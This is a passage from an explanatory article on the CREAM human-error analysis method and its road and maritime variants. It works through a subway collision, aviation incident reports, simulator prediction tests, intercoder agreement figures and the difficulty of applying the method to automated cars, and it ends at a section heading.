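The subway's own rules support that choice. A train has gone "too far" if it passes a red signal, which marks the place where it has to stop. "Too fast" requires a speed that the operator should have kept to, and the rule for a yellow signal was only "Proceed with caution, be prepared to stop." An operator could pass a yellow signal at full speed without exceeding any stated limit. The board wanted the company to set a maximum speed for trains passing a yellow signal, and under such a rule an analyst could have coded the same driving as too fast. In *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis*, Wikstrand (1999) also used CREAM to analyze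 a railway accident, a 1996 collision between the Swedish towns of Eksjö and Nässjö, and attributed it to speeding.

"Timing, omitted" most closely describes what the operator did, because he applied full throttle on the approach to the bridge and then did not respond to a yellow or a red signal. "Too far" instead describes the train's movement, which also depended on its brakes and the length of the block.

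Even "too far" can mean two things, because the train passed the signal and then continued into the train ahead. It was travelling at 34 to 36 miles per hour and hit the other train about seven seconds after the emergency brakes came on. A train covers about 113 metres in seven seconds at 36 miles per hour, and less when braking, so the gap was shorter than that. The short gap explains why passing the red signal led to a collision, but not why the train passed the signal, which it had already done when the brakes came on. An analyst could record either error as "distance, too far", but would include the signal spacing in the tree only if the error was defined as travelling as far as the other train, rather than as passing the signal.

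#### Following the branches

The tree below uses the wider definition. Only the two links from Hollnagel's observation table come from the published scheme. The others illustrate how an analyst might apply the method to the board's evidence, and they aren't Hollnagel's own tracing.

| Consequent | Antecedent | Evidence | Status of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, too far | Observation missed | The operator did not respond to the yellow or red signal | Illustration |
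| Observation missed | Fatigue | The operator was probably asleep | Observation table, indirect |
| Fatigue | Irregular working hours | He had just changed from sleeping at night to working at night | Illustration |
| Observation missed | Missing information | Nobody told him that a train had stopped ahead | Observation table, indirect |
| Missing information | Inadequate procedure | Few of the staff interviewed could state the radio rule correctly | Illustration |
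| Distance, too far | Design failure | The block was too short for the train to stop | Illustration |
| Design failure | Management problem | The company relied on operators to obey the signals | Illustration |

The first branch depends on an inference that the operator was asleep, since he had died and nobody had seen him sleeping. The board's evidence was indirect but consistent. Emergency brakes make a distinctive noise that any crew member would recognise, yet he had apparently not tried to leave the cab in the seven seconds before impact. The position of his body also suggested sleep, though the board allowed that he might have just woken and been too disoriented to react. It was his first working night after a weekend of sleeping at night, and supervisors had reprimanded him in 1989 for napping at work. A colleague said that she and other operators struggled to stay awake between 3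 and 6 a.m.

Choosing among the permitted links is harder here than the evidence would suggest. A missed observation has five direct general antecedents. Equipment failure is unlikely because another operator could see the signals, and functional impairment is unlikely because colleagues had noticed no impairment. A faulty diagnosis or an inadequate plan would require an operator who was awake and thinking about the signals. The fifth, inattention, is true of anyone asleep but explains very little. Fatigue has much better support, but Hollnagel listed it only under false observation, which makes it an indirect antecedent of a missed observation. An analyst who stopped at the first direct antecedent that seemed to fit would record inattention and might never ask about the operator's shifts.

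The evidence on missing information is weaker. Operators who stopped at a red signal had to radio the command centre immediately, but the operator of the stopped train had not done so. In the rule book, this instruction came after the procedure for "keying by", or moving past a red signal, so operators could conclude that they had to call only if they wanted permission to move. The board and a committee of the New York City Council each interviewed operators and dispatchers, and few could describe the requirement correctly. These interviews show that the rule confused people, but not that it confused the stopped train's operator. The board concluded only that a warning might have prevented the accident. A radio warning could have helped the second operator if he had been awake to hear it, or if it had woken him.

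An analyst could also treat the missing radio call as a separate error mode, "timing, omitted", and trace its causes in a second tree. The first tree would then have one fewer branch even though the facts were the same, so the number of branches is a poor measure of how complicated an accident was.

The evidence for the technical branch is strong. Separate tests by the board and the transit company, and surveys by independent contractors, found that most signal blocks in the system did not have enough room for emergency braking. According to Wikipedia's *1995 Williamsburg Bridge subway collision*, the company had not replaced some of the signals since 1918, so their positions predated its faster, more powerful cars. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so with the same brakes, a train going 25% faster needs about 56% more track to stop.

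This finding is difficult to code. "Equipment failure" suggests a malfunction, but the signals and the trip arm worked as designed. "Design failure" fits better, although the original design may have been adequate for the trains of its time. In that case, the failure was the company's decision to run faster trains through the same blocks. *Subway FAQ*, a chronology of accidents on the system, reports that investigators also blamed poor brake performance, which would justify another branch for the train's own equipment.

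#### Deciding where to stop

The remedies depend on how far back the analyst searches. If the search stops at the missed observation, the natural response is to tell operators to watch the signals. If it stops at fatigue, the response is to teach staff about sleep, which the board recommended. Going one step further, to the irregular working hours, would point to changing the shift pattern, but none of the board's four recommendations to the company called for that. The board did propose letting operators take short naps during long breaks, citing research on airline pilots, and it objected to punishing operators for a physiological condition.

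The technical branch leads to more reliable remedies. The company had already posted speed limits at some sites, and it was improving its trains' brakes and reducing the acceleration of its newer cars. The board considered this insufficient and suggested measures such as respacing the signals or installing more signals that stay red for a train approaching too fast. The next question is why the short blocks had remained in use. Company officials had testified that the system was safe when operators followed the rules, which supports an entry for a management problem. An analyst might then ask whether the company had lacked the money to rebuild its signals, but the board's letter contains no evidence of this, so the branch ends there.

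An alert operator would have stopped the train, and a long enough block would have stopped it even with the operator asleep. Neither cause is therefore the single root cause, although a long enough block would protect passengers from far more kinds of error. The tree doesn't show this difference because its links have no weights. The board did distinguish between the two, describing human error as the immediate cause but the collision as "the result of a system design error".

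### CREAM Navigator

Even this small tree needs careful record-keeping. An analyst tracing the operator's fatigue back to his working hours has to remember that the missing information and the short block still need to be traced. Each new antecedent may require a different table, and an entry may appear in several places in the tree. According to Hollnagel, the early hypertext versions only partly eased this problem. Baxter considered MacSHAPA, a program for analysing sequences of events, but it could not build causal trees or restrict analysts to the permitted antecedents, so he used a spreadsheet and wrote additional software for both tasks.

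The best-known tool came later, from a psychology research course. *CREAM Navigator* (Serwy, 2007) describes a browser-based program that moves through the tables and automatically finds the next step in the analysis. Serwy built it under the guidance of Esa Rantanen. The first version handled only the retrospective tables, and a separate prototype gave analysts a workspace for their results. By version 0.5.01, Serwy had combined the two and added ratings for the performance conditions and a way to save and reload an analysis. These features address the bookkeeping problem, since an analyst can stop halfway through a tree and return to it later.

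The program finds the permitted antecedents, but the analyst has to decide which of them the evidence supports. For the subway operator, it could display the five direct causes of a missed observation, but it couldn't determine that he had been asleep. Its results also depend on an accurate copy of the tables. In December 2011, Serwy corrected an error in the table for the ninth performance condition, more than four years after releasing that version of the program.

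## First applications and tests in aviation and nuclear power

Baxter adapted Hollnagel's tables to aviation for his doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham, completed in October 2000. He studied "state misinterpretation", in which a crew acts, or fails to act, because it wrongly believes that everything is normal. For example, pilots may think they are still climbing towards their assigned altitude when they have already passed it. Baxter had meant to study chemical plants, but the data were not available in time, so he used the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. Pilots and air traffic controllers voluntarily report incidents to it, and the 1997 edition that Baxter used held about 66,000 reports.

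### Selecting and coding the reports

The database had no category for state misinterpretation, so Baxter searched the narratives for wording that suggested it. He limited the search to passenger flights flown by airline pilots with more than 1,000 hours' experience, and to the period from January 1996 to April 1997, so that the crews would have worked with similar equipment and rules. This left 1,544 reports, 643 of which had wording that suggested the crew knew what information mattered but had not consulted all of it. Baxter read these and removed 99 irrelevant reports, including several about maintenance and one about an aircraft on fire. He removed another 51 because their account of the causes was missing or unclear, which left 493.

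Baxter added 4 general and 36 specific consequents to the tables as he coded. He added a specific antecedent only if it appeared in a report or in the aviation literature. He also dropped two of Hollnagel's methods for narrowing the search: rating the performance conditions and distinguishing direct from indirect antecedents. The thesis therefore tests the tables and links more than the whole 1998 procedure.

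The 493 reports contained 510 error modes, because fifteen incidents had two and one had three:

| Error mode | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 169 | 33% |
| Timing or duration | 128 | 25% |
| Sequence | 97 | 19% |
| Wrong object | 69 | 14% |
| Direction | 30 | 6% |
| Speed | 17 | 3% |
| Force | 0 | 0% |

These numbers partly reflect Baxter's definitions and what pilots choose to report. He had widened "distance" to include climbing or descending too far, and missed altitudes have long been the most common anomaly in the database. He explains the absence of "force" by saying that pilots who pull too hard on the controls feel the aircraft respond and correct the error at once, so they have nothing to report.

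### Report 326750

Baxter illustrates the coding with a simplified example. In report 326750, a controller told a crew cruising at 29,000 feet to descend and cross a navigation point at 25,000 feet. The pilots worked out where to begin the descent, then became "preoccupied with cockpit procs and duties". They noticed how far they had flown just as the controller asked them to descend. By then they expected to miss the altitude restriction by a mile or two, so the controller gave them a new one, and the flight continued without further trouble.

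| Step | Code | Evidence in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Error mode | Timing, too late | The controller had to prompt the descent |
| General antecedent | Distraction | The crew was "preoccupied" |
| Specific antecedent | Competing task | Cockpit procedures and duties |

The chain is short and each step has support in the pilots' own words, but another analyst could reasonably have added "observation missed", because the pilots had not kept track of their distance from the descent point. Baxter included that step in two other sequences of this type of incident, where a competing task caused a distraction, which caused a missed observation, which caused a late action. Whether the step belongs in report 326750 depends on how much an analyst infers from the word "noticed".

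### The most frequent chains

To analyze chains, Baxter kept the 11 types of misinterpretation that had each produced at least 20 sequences, where a sequence is one path from an error mode to the end of a branch. These types account for 513 sequences and 268 of the 493 reports. In the most common chain, a competing task caused a distraction, which caused a missed observation. This chain appeared in 106 of the 513 sequences, or 21%.

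The same chain could lead to different visible errors. Among crews who wrongly believed they were descending fast enough, this chain preceded a late action twice, a wrong distance twice and a wrong speed twice. An analyst who sorted these incidents only by error mode would have put them in three groups and might have missed their shared cause. This is the best evidence in the thesis for recording links as well as labels.

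In 112 sequences, crews misunderstood the altitude a controller had cleared them to, and 23 of these included a communication failure that Baxter attributed to mishearing. He suggests that pilots sometimes heard the altitude they expected, and that controllers, who are supposed to check the instruction as the pilot reads it back, may have made the same mistake.

Baxter selected the reports by searching for signs that a crew had not consulted all the available information, and his search phrases included failures to see, hear or notice something. The sample was therefore bound to contain many missed observations, which makes their frequency less informative. The later links in the chain are better evidence, because none of the search phrases mentioned distractions or competing tasks.

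Baxter concludes that better management of the crew's actions could have prevented most of the incidents. The stop rules make that conclusion almost unavoidable, because the branch ends at "competing task" and the tree contains only facts about the crew. Most of the competing tasks were legitimate parts of flying, such as running a checklist, watching for other aircraft or listening to recorded airport information. An investigator would want to know why they came up when the crew had to watch the altimeter. The reason might lie in the airline's procedures or the controller's timing, though the pilots who wrote the reports may not have known it.

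His tables also offer another route. They list "parallel tasks" as a specific antecedent of "excessive demand", which falls under working conditions in the organisation family. Baxter used this entry to explain a missed observation in two sequences about crews who had not obtained clearance to land. In twelve others of the same type, he used distraction and a competing task. Either explanation fits a crew with too many things to do, but distraction puts the cause in the person, while excessive demand puts it in the organisation.

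### One analyst, coding twice

About 12 months after the original coding, Baxter recoded a sample of 25 reports and obtained 94.5% agreement with his earlier codes. He calls this an inter-rater measure, "Cohen's Kappa", but he was the only rater, and kappa is not a percentage of agreement.

The 94.5% figure could be a simple percentage of agreement or a true kappa. No whole number of reports out of 25 gives 94.5%, so if it is a simple percentage, he must have compared units smaller than a report, such as individual codes. If the two codings matched on 24 of the 25 reports, and chance would have produced 27% agreement, kappa would be (0.96 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or 0.945. Agreement is high either way, so the loose terminology matters less than the fact that the same person did all the coding.

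An analyst can be consistent over time and still disagree with other analysts. Suppose one analyst always codes a busy cockpit as "distraction, competing task" and another always codes it as "excessive demand, parallel tasks". Each would repeat their own coding a year later, but their codings would never match. Baxter's test could detect carelessness or drifting standards, but not a personal habit of interpretation, because he brought the same habits to both rounds. He may also have remembered some of the reports.

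Baxter describes the test as "very much a compromise solution" and asks readers to treat the size of the figure with caution. He thought a second analyst would have needed weeks to learn about aviation, human error, the database and the adapted method. Researchers studying road accidents did later compare several analysts working on the same cases.

### Predicting operators' errors at Halden

Agreement between analysts would show that they use the tables in the same way, but the links in the tables could still be wrong. One way to test the links is to use them to predict, from causes, which errors people will make, and then watch what they do.

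Baxter made informal predictions of this kind from the nature of each task. Some were almost certain to be right. For example, a crew that moves away from the gate wrongly believing that the ground staff have given the signal has by definition moved too early, and 20 of the 21 sequences had that error mode. His predictions were less accurate where several errors were possible. He expected crews on the wrong route to have followed the wrong chart or plan, a "wrong object" error, but only 14 of 76 sequences took that form, compared with 23 errors of timing and 18 of direction.

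Researchers at Halden in Norway ran more formal tests, using a nuclear control-room simulator. The forward procedure uses the same linked groups as the backward one. *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)* describes an analyst who breaks the task into steps, rates the performance conditions and chooses a starting event. The analyst then arranges the tables as a grid, with antecedents as columns and consequents as rows, and marks the rows linked to the starting event. If that event is "missing information", for example, the marked rows include "wrong identification", because Hollnagel's observation table links the two. The analyst then looks up each marked consequent as an antecedent and marks its linked rows, continuing until no path remains.

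Hollnagel, Kaarstad and Lee (1999), in *Error mode prediction*, used this approach to predict the errors of professional nuclear operators working with different alarm systems. They report that the predictions were correct in more than 70% of cases. The online summary gives a 68.6% match between predicted errors and actual occurrences and outcomes, citing a 1998 publication by the same researchers.

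Neither percentage alone shows how much the tables contributed, because someone who always guesses the most common error can often be right without them. In Baxter's sample, always guessing "distance" would have been correct for a third of the error modes. A fair test would compare CREAM's predictions with such a guess or with an experienced operator's predictions.

Hollnagel and colleagues also found that the coverage of the predictions depended critically on how comprehensive the task analysis was. If the analysts list ten steps and an operator makes an error at an eleventh, the analysts will miss that error even if all their predictions are accurate.

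The follow-up was less successful. In *A Simulator Study of CREAM to Predict Cognitive Errors* (2003), from a May 2001 workshop, the Halden researchers chose two rather difficult fault scenarios. For several points in each, they predicted which error was most likely if the operator made one. They then ran each scenario 15 times with different operators. The scorers had no substantive prior knowledge of the experiment or the techniques. This made the test stricter, because scorers who know the predictions, or know the method well, may interpret an ambiguous action as the error they expect.

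Some of the predictions succeeded, but the researchers found the results generally less encouraging than before. They reported problems with both the technique and the data, and concluded that the technique needed further development before it could be reliable and valid for research or practical safety assessments. The scenarios were difficult and the scorers were new to the method, and it is hard to say which change was responsible for the weaker results. The links may have been poor, the errors may have been harder to predict, or the scorers may have misclassified errors that the researchers had predicted correctly.

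Later researchers addressed the lack of a comparison by testing several methods on the same scenarios. In 2014 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published the lessons of the International HRA Empirical Study, which compared predictions from a set of human reliability methods with how crews performed in the Halden simulator. A poor score for only one method suggests a problem with that method rather than a difficult task, which would tend to lower all the scores.

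### From prediction to explanation

A correct prediction supports only the general claim that a condition and a type of error are linked. It does not show what caused a particular error, because inferring a condition from an error is a different problem from predicting an error from a condition.

Suppose that crews perform a task 1,000 times and are distracted on 50 of those occasions. If they act late on 35 of the 50, predicting lateness from distraction will be right 70% of the time. Now suppose that they also act late on 95 of the other 950 occasions, for unrelated reasons. Distraction can then account for at most 35 of the 130 late actions, or 27%. An analyst who attributed every late action to distraction would be wrong nearly three times out of four, even though the forward prediction had performed as well as the one at Halden. Establishing the cause of a particular late action requires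 evidence from that case, such as the pilots' statement in report 326750 that other duties had preoccupied them.

Poor predictions do not refute explanations made afterwards. Nobody could have predicted that the subway operator on the Williamsburg Bridge would fall asleep, but evidence collected later made it likely that he had. Repeated failures to predict errors would, however, weaken the case for restricting analysts to the permitted links. If those links predict errors no better than others would, the tables may be leading analysts to miss real causes.

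The Halden experiments also tested only part of the network. A simulator session can show how an alarm display affects what an operator notices, but not whether a management problem leads to a design failure over several years. Neither the successful nor the unsuccessful predictions are therefore evidence about the links within the organisation family.

The scoring in the later experiment bears more directly on retrospective analysis, because the scorers, like accident analysts, had to classify operators' errors after the event. Baxter had only the pilots' written accounts, while the scorers had videotapes, eye-movement recordings, the operators' spoken thoughts and an expert's running commentary. Even with these sources, the researchers reported problems with the data.

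## Versions for road traffic and shipping, 2002 to 2025

Baxter could compare his coding only with his own earlier coding. Road safety researchers later had seven analysts each study one set of accidents using the Driving Reliability and Error Analysis Method (DREAM), a version of CREAM that Mikael Ljung first set out in a 2002 master's thesis at Linköping University in Sweden. DREAM keeps Hollnagel's phenotypes, genotypes and links, but has different tables and stricter rules for using them.

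*Manual for DREAM version 3.2* (Ljung Aust, Habibovic and colleagues, 2012) describes how the method developed. SafetyNet, a European road safety project, translated version 2.1 into English and adapted it to traffic in other countries under the name SafetyNet Accident Causation System (SNACS), changing some genotypes but keeping the method the same. Analysts in Sweden and elsewhere suggested improvements, and a group led by the traffic psychologist Henriette Wallén Warner used them to produce DREAM 3.0 in 2008. Version 3.1 added detail about where drivers direct their attention, because researchers had begun to analyse video recorded in cars. Version 3.2 added causes specific to motorcycles and mopeds.

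The developers wanted to help engineers design driver-assistance systems, especially ones that reduce risk while a person is still driving. The tables therefore cover the reasons for losing control in detail, but not the driver's emergency response afterwards.

### Changes to the scheme

DREAM has six error modes: timing, speed, distance, direction, force and object. It leaves out CREAM's other two, duration and sequence, so an omitted action is now classified only under timing.

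Analysts choose the error mode for the moment when the driver loses control, but several modes can fit. If a car overtakes near the top of a hill and hits an oncoming car, the driver may have started too early, had too short a stretch of free road, or driven too slowly to get past in time. In the manual's example, the car was doing 160 kilometres an hour where the limit was 110, so slowness is a poor explanation. The manual prefers "timing, too early", because drivers learn not to overtake without a clear view.

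This choice matters less than it did in CREAM, where different error modes had different direct antecedents. In DREAM, all six error modes lead to the same genotypes, so an analyst who picks a poor one can still find the right causes. But the error mode no longer narrows the search. In one of the manual's examples, a driver leaving a parking space presses the accelerator instead of the brake. Her causal tree contains only the error mode, "object, adjacent object", because none of the shared causes fits the evidence. With a list of causes specific to wrong-object errors, the analyst might at least have asked about the pedals.

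Version 3.0 also dropped indirect links, which are antecedents borrowed from other rows. Some of Hollnagel's indirect links became direct. For example, DREAM links fatigue directly to the error modes, whereas CREAM linked it only indirectly to the sleeping subway operator's missed observation. If a link is missing, the developers now recommend updating the scheme.

The tables in version 3.2 contain 52 general genotypes: 20 for the driver, 9 for the vehicle, 11 for the traffic environment and 12 for organisations. A literature review published with version 3.0 documents the research behind the links. As in CREAM, analysts need evidence from the accident before they use a link.

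DREAM has three stop rules, because it divides CREAM's second one in two:

1. A branch ends at a specific genotype.
2. A branch ends if the tables list no antecedents for the current consequent.
3. A branch ends if the tables list antecedents but the evidence supports none of them.

Recording which rule applied is useful because the second rule indicates a limit of the scheme and the third indicates a limit of the investigation. Analysts also rate their confidence in each branch. For a high rating, the scene must be examined promptly, interviews must take place within two days, and the evidence from the scene and the interviews must agree. The rating is normally low if the driver was not interviewed. These ratings describe the quality of the evidence, not how much a cause contributed, so the links still have no weights.

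### Driver A and the hedge

The manual's main example is a collision at a T-junction. Driver A, a 38-year-old woman, was on a priority road about 200 metres from home, driving at 45 to 50 kilometres an hour where the limit was 50. Driver B came out of the side road, and A hit the left side of B's car without braking. A said there had been no other traffic, that she knew the junction was difficult, and that she had been thinking about what her husband might have made for dinner. A two-metre hedge blocked the view. The local authorities had asked its owner to cut it down, without success.

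The analyst makes a separate tree for each road user. Driver A's tree begins when driver B's car starts to block her lane. She was within the speed limit and did nothing to avoid the other car, so the error mode is "timing, no action".

| Consequent | Antecedent | Evidence | End of branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing, no action | Misjudgement of situation | A thought the junction was free | |
| Misjudgement of situation | Missed observation | A said there was no other traffic | |
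| Missed observation | Permanent obstruction of view | The hedge | |
| Permanent obstruction of view | Inadequate road design | The authorities knew about the hedge but had not solved the problem | Rule 2 |
| Misjudgement of situation | Attention on something other than the critical event | A was thinking about dinner | |
| Attention on something other than the critical event | Daydreaming (specific) | The same statement | Rule 1 |
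| Misjudgement of situation | Expectance of certain behaviours | Traffic from the side road had to give way | Rule 2 |

Two of the choices depend on fine distinctions. The analyst ruled out "incomplete judgement of situation" because it applies only if A could not reasonably have predicted the event, and she had experienced similar conflicts there before. The analyst chose "missed observation" over "late observation" because A noticed B only after entering the junction.

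Other parts of the tree are less convincing. "Inadequate road design" is a poor label for a failure to make somebody trim a hedge. The daydreaming may have made no difference, since an attentive driver could not have seen through the hedge either. One who knew the junction might have slowed down, but the tree lists both causes without showing whether either would have been enough on its own.

The manual codes the same collision again from a shorter description, which mentions A's low attention but not the dinner or the authorities' request. The resulting tree includes neither daydreaming nor road design. Its hedge branch is also wrongly ended under rule 2, as though the tables had no antecedents for an obstructed view, although the longer version uses one. Rule 3 would have been correct. Since even the manual mixes up the two rules, a database of stop rules would need checking before anyone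 used it to find gaps in the scheme.

B had stopped at the give-way line, looked both ways and driven on. Her error mode is "timing, too early", and its causes are a misjudgement, a missed observation, the hedge and "inadequate information design". The last of these refers to the painted line, which was too far back for a driver stopped there to see traffic from the left. B's tree therefore leads to a different remedy, repainting the line further forward, which would help future drivers in her position even if the hedge stayed.

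### Combining the trees of many drivers

Because all trees use the same entries and links, researchers can overlay them and count how often each entry occurs in each position. Ljung Aust, Fagerlind and Sagberg did this in *Causation patterns and data collection blind spots for fatal intersection accidents*, using data from Norway, where teams from the public roads administration investigate every fatal crash. Of the 559 fatal crashes from 2005 to 2007, the researchers analysed 28 at intersections, involving 57 drivers. Ljung Aust coded all 28 crashes.

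They combined the trees of the 28 drivers who were turning and, separately, those of the 29 who were going straight. Akhtar, Ljung Aust and colleagues (2010), in *Factors contributing to road fatalities*, the full project report, give these counts:

| Entry | Turning | Going straight |
|---|---|---|
| Timing, too early | 24 | 1 |
| Timing, no action | 1 | 12 |
| Speed, too high | 1 | 8 |
| Misjudgement of situation | 26 | 27 |
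| Missed observation | 18 | 4 |
| Inattention | 13 | 5 |
| Expectance of certain behaviours | 10 | 21 |
| Permanent obstruction of view | 9 | 3 |
| Under the influence of substances | 1 | 5 |

The typical turning driver set off too early after failing to see the other vehicle. Obstructed views and other traffic that needed attention contributed. Some drivers had looked only far enough down the road to see vehicles travelling at about the legal speed, so they missed a speeding motorcycle. The typical driver going straight expected the turning driver to give way, and reacted late or not at all. Counting error modes alone would have shown that the two groups made different errors, but not why.

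"Misjudgement of situation" is much less informative because it occurs about as often in both groups and appears in nearly every tree. The expectation that others will behave in a certain way is the most common explanation for the drivers going straight, but the 3.2 tables list no antecedents for it. An analyst therefore can't use them to examine whether the road layout encouraged the expectation.

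Combining trees also loses information. Suppose that in one crash a hedge caused a missed observation, which caused a misjudgement. In another, a distraction caused a missed observation, which led directly to a late action. The combined tree would contain a path from the hedge through the missed observation to the late action, although this happened in neither crash. Researchers who find an interesting path therefore have to check the individual trees to see whether it occurred.

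The counts also depend on what the original investigators looked for. Permanent obstructions appear nine times for turning drivers and three times for those going straight, although a hedge that blocks one driver's view of the other usually blocks both views. Ljung Aust and colleagues suggest that the investigators unintentionally looked harder for explanations of the turning driver's behaviour because that driver was usually legally at fault. Causes distant from the crash were rare. In the trees of the 28 turning drivers, the organisation family appears only three times, once each for time pressure, inadequate training and inadequate road design.

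Fatigue does not appear in any of the 57 trees. Perhaps none of the drivers was tired, but the investigation reports gave reasons for including a factor and seldom for ruling one out. The investigators also relied on the police and rarely interviewed drivers themselves, and at least one person had died in each crash. According to the manual, an analysis should include evidence against plausible causes as well as for them, such as a note that someone driving at night was not tired. Without such notes, readers can't tell whether a cause with a count of zero in the combined tree was absent or was never checked.

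### Adding a factor without breaking the network

The developers deliberately left many possible causes out of DREAM. The manual's example is a grand piano falling on a car, which could happen but is not worth including in the tables. They expect the scheme to change as researchers find new types of accident or new evidence, and they set rules for changing it. Anyone who adds or removes a genotype, or alters a link, must check that every general consequent still appears somewhere as a general antecedent. A new general genotype needs a clear definition, and a new specific one needs examples. The manual recommends that only people who know the accident model, the scheme and the method well should make changes.

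The check on antecedents prevents researchers from adding entries that analysts can't reach. Suppose a researcher adds "unenforced safety order" to describe the hedge properly, and gives it a row with its own possible causes. Analysts work backwards, so they will reach that row only if another row, such as the one for an obstructed view, lists the new entry as an antecedent.

Analysts may still fail to find an entry that passes this check. If two new genotypes list only each other as antecedents, both satisfy the rule, but no path from an error mode leads to either. The check also can't establish that a new link is true. The literature review served that purpose for version 3.0, but Baxter's added links had no such review.

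### Seven coders, four accidents

In *The intercoder agreement when using the Driving Reliability and Error Analysis Method*, Wallén Warner and Sandin (2010) asked seven coders from different European countries to analyse the same four accident scenarios with DREAM 3.0. Such tests are rare in road accident research, and this one avoids the main weakness of Baxter's test.

| | Average agreement | Range |
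|---|---|---|
| Genotypes | 83% | 74–94% |
| Phenotypes | 78% | 57–100% |

The coders agreed less about the phenotypes, although these are meant to be the observable part. Choosing a phenotype in DREAM still requires judging when the driver lost control and which physical dimension best describes the loss, as the overtaking example illustrates. Version 3.2 later added a list of "precipitating events", which describe only how the vehicles moved, to help analysts identify that moment. The manual allowed for removing the list if it proved a hindrance.

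How much agreement these percentages show depends on how they were calculated. The lowest phenotype figure, 57%, matches four coders out of seven, so the percentages may be the share of coders who chose the most common code. If so, pairs of coders agreed less often than the percentages suggest. When four coders choose one code and three choose another, only 9 of the 21 possible pairs agree, or 43%.

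Some agreement between coders would also occur by chance. Suppose that pairs of coders did agree on 78% of phenotypes, and that they used each code as often as Ljung Aust did for the 57 Norwegian drivers. Timing accounted for 46 of those phenotypes, speed for 9, and force and object for 1 each. Two people choosing at random in these proportions would agree 68% of the time, so kappa would be (0.78 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.3. If the 78% also required agreement on the specific form, such as too early or too late, chance agreement would fall to 29% and kappa would rise to about 0.69. On the scale in UCSB Library Research Data Services' *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025), 0.69 is moderate and 0.3 is below fair.

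The genotype figure of 83% is even more sensitive to the method of calculation. DREAM 3.0 had 51 genotypes, and a single tree uses only a few. If two coders each chose five and had just one in common, they would disagree about eight genotypes but agree that one was present and the other 42 were absent. Their agreement would be 43 out of 51, or 84%, but kappa, which corrects for chance, would be only 0.11. If the researchers instead counted only the genotypes that at least one coder chose, 83% would be an impressive result. Correcting for chance could therefore reduce the reported agreement slightly or greatly, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

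The percentages also cover only agreement on the entries, not on the links between them. Two coders could both record inattention and a missed observation, but one could treat the inattention as the cause of the missed observation while the other treats both as separate causes of a misjudgement. Agreement on the links is at least as important, because they are the method's main advantage over flat labels. Wallén Warner and Sandin did find the exercise useful for diagnosis, because disagreements can reveal weak definitions, insufficient training or unclear accident descriptions.

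### Fatigue at sea

In shipping, researchers used CREAM itself rather than DREAM. In *Common patterns in aggregated accident analysis charts from human fatigue-related groundings*, Akhtar and Utne started with 176 British and Norwegian investigation reports and selected 33 fatigue-related accidents that happened between 1999 and 2011. They coded the accidents with a later version of Serwy's browser tool and combined the trees as the road researchers had done.

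| Entry | 16 collisions | 17 groundings |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue or performance variability | 16 | 16 |
| Irregular working hours | 15 | 12 |
| Missed observation | 9 | 15 |
| Communication failure | 11 | 4 |
| Inadequate procedure | 8 | 11 |
| Excessive demands | 1 | 10 |

The groundings were mostly simple. A tired officer, often alone on watch in calm weather, fell asleep or overlooked shallow water clearly marked on the chart, and the ship missed a turn. All but one of the groundings happened between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. Collisions happened mostly in the daytime and evening and needed more entries to describe. The crews had usually seen the other ship, but they misjudged its movements, acted too late or failed to speak up. In one case, a pilot was still searching for the right radio channel when the collision was imminent.

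Irregular working hours were present in 27 of the 33 accidents, but this overall frequency is weaker evidence than it appears because the selection criteria partly produced it. Akhtar and Utne included an accident if the investigators had suspected fatigue, or if they themselves judged that at least two known fatigue factors were present, and those factors included shift work and work schedules. The contrast between collisions and groundings is more informative because the same criteria applied to both.

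One grounding is missing from the table's first row because of a fault in the permitted links. The analysts knew that fatigue had played a part in all 17 groundings, since the sample was chosen on that basis, and the scheme had an entry for it. But in one case their earlier choices led them down a path where fatigue was not an option, whereas with a flat list of labels they would have ticked "fatigue".

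The tables also had no entry for alcohol or for being asleep. The officer had been drinking in about 21% of the accidents and had fallen asleep in about 40%, so Akhtar and Utne had to report both outside the trees. DREAM has an entry for the influence of substances, which suggests how much it helps to adapt a scheme to its field. Akhtar and Utne recommend a maritime version with more precise definitions, entries for navigation equipment, and separate codes for different watch patterns.

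They drew plain lines instead of arrows between the entries because communication failure could be either a cause or an effect of fatigue. This was honest, but it made the causal tree less useful, because a shipping company can see that two problems are connected but not which one to fix first.

Akhtar and Utne cite the DREAM agreement figures as evidence that other researchers can reproduce CREAM results. That inference is doubtful, because the DREAM manual defines its genotypes and gives examples, whereas CREAM, as they observe, leaves much of the interpretation to the analyst. Akhtar and Utne also made both the individual trees and the combined ones, which they acknowledge as a possible weakness.

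### Automated vehicles

DREAM assumes that a person is driving, so an analyst who applies it to an automated car first has to decide where the software belongs. Suppose the car turns left in front of a motorcycle. If the analyst treats the software as the driver, "missed observation" can mean that it failed to detect the motorcycle, and "misjudgement of time gaps" that it predicted the motorcycle's speed wrongly. The distinction between not detecting something and misjudging it is still useful here. But fear, excitement seeking and most of the other personal factors have no obvious counterpart in software, and the tables have no entries for training data or a faulty update.

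The software could instead count as part of the vehicle. The nearest entries are then "equipment failure" and "unpredictable system characteristics", and a person supervising the car can still be treated as the driver. This works if a sensor breaks, but works badly if every component runs as designed and the car still makes a poor decision.

Chajmowicz et al. (2024) take a third approach, proposing explanatory factors for the failures of both human and automated drivers on journeys where the two share the driving or hand it over. In a student project at Loughborough University, Soma (2024) tried DREAM on an automated-vehicle crash alongside two other methods: Bowtie, which diagrams the threats and consequences around an event, and STAMP-CAST, which analysts use to find inadequate control throughout a system. Soma then applied the method that performed best to five crashes investigated by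 the NTSB. The project was mainly about how people behave with automated vehicles, so its analysis still focused on the person. One crash is also too few to rank the methods, since a different method might perform best on another crash.

Automated cars also pose a problem of evidence, because DREAM relies on interviews to establish what a driver saw and expected. Driving software can't be interviewed, so analysts would have to give nearly every branch about it a low confidence rating, even if the car had recorded exactly which objects it detected. When the developers adapted version 3.1 to video studies without interviews, they added entries that analysts could support from recordings. A similar revision for automated cars would need access to the manufacturers' logs.

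Even with complete logs, an analyst may not be able to make the same entries for every car. *CRASH* (Silva, Yasmin and Shoker, 2026) covers 2,168 incidents reported to the US road safety regulator. It notes that designs range from modular systems to end-to-end ones, which limits standardised investigation. In a modular system, one component detects objects and another plans the route, so an analyst may be able to tell a missed observation from a bad plan. An end-to-end system learns to turn sensor data directly into driving commands, and its logs may contain no point where observation stops and planning begins.

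## The systems critique and Hollnagel's withdrawal of the method

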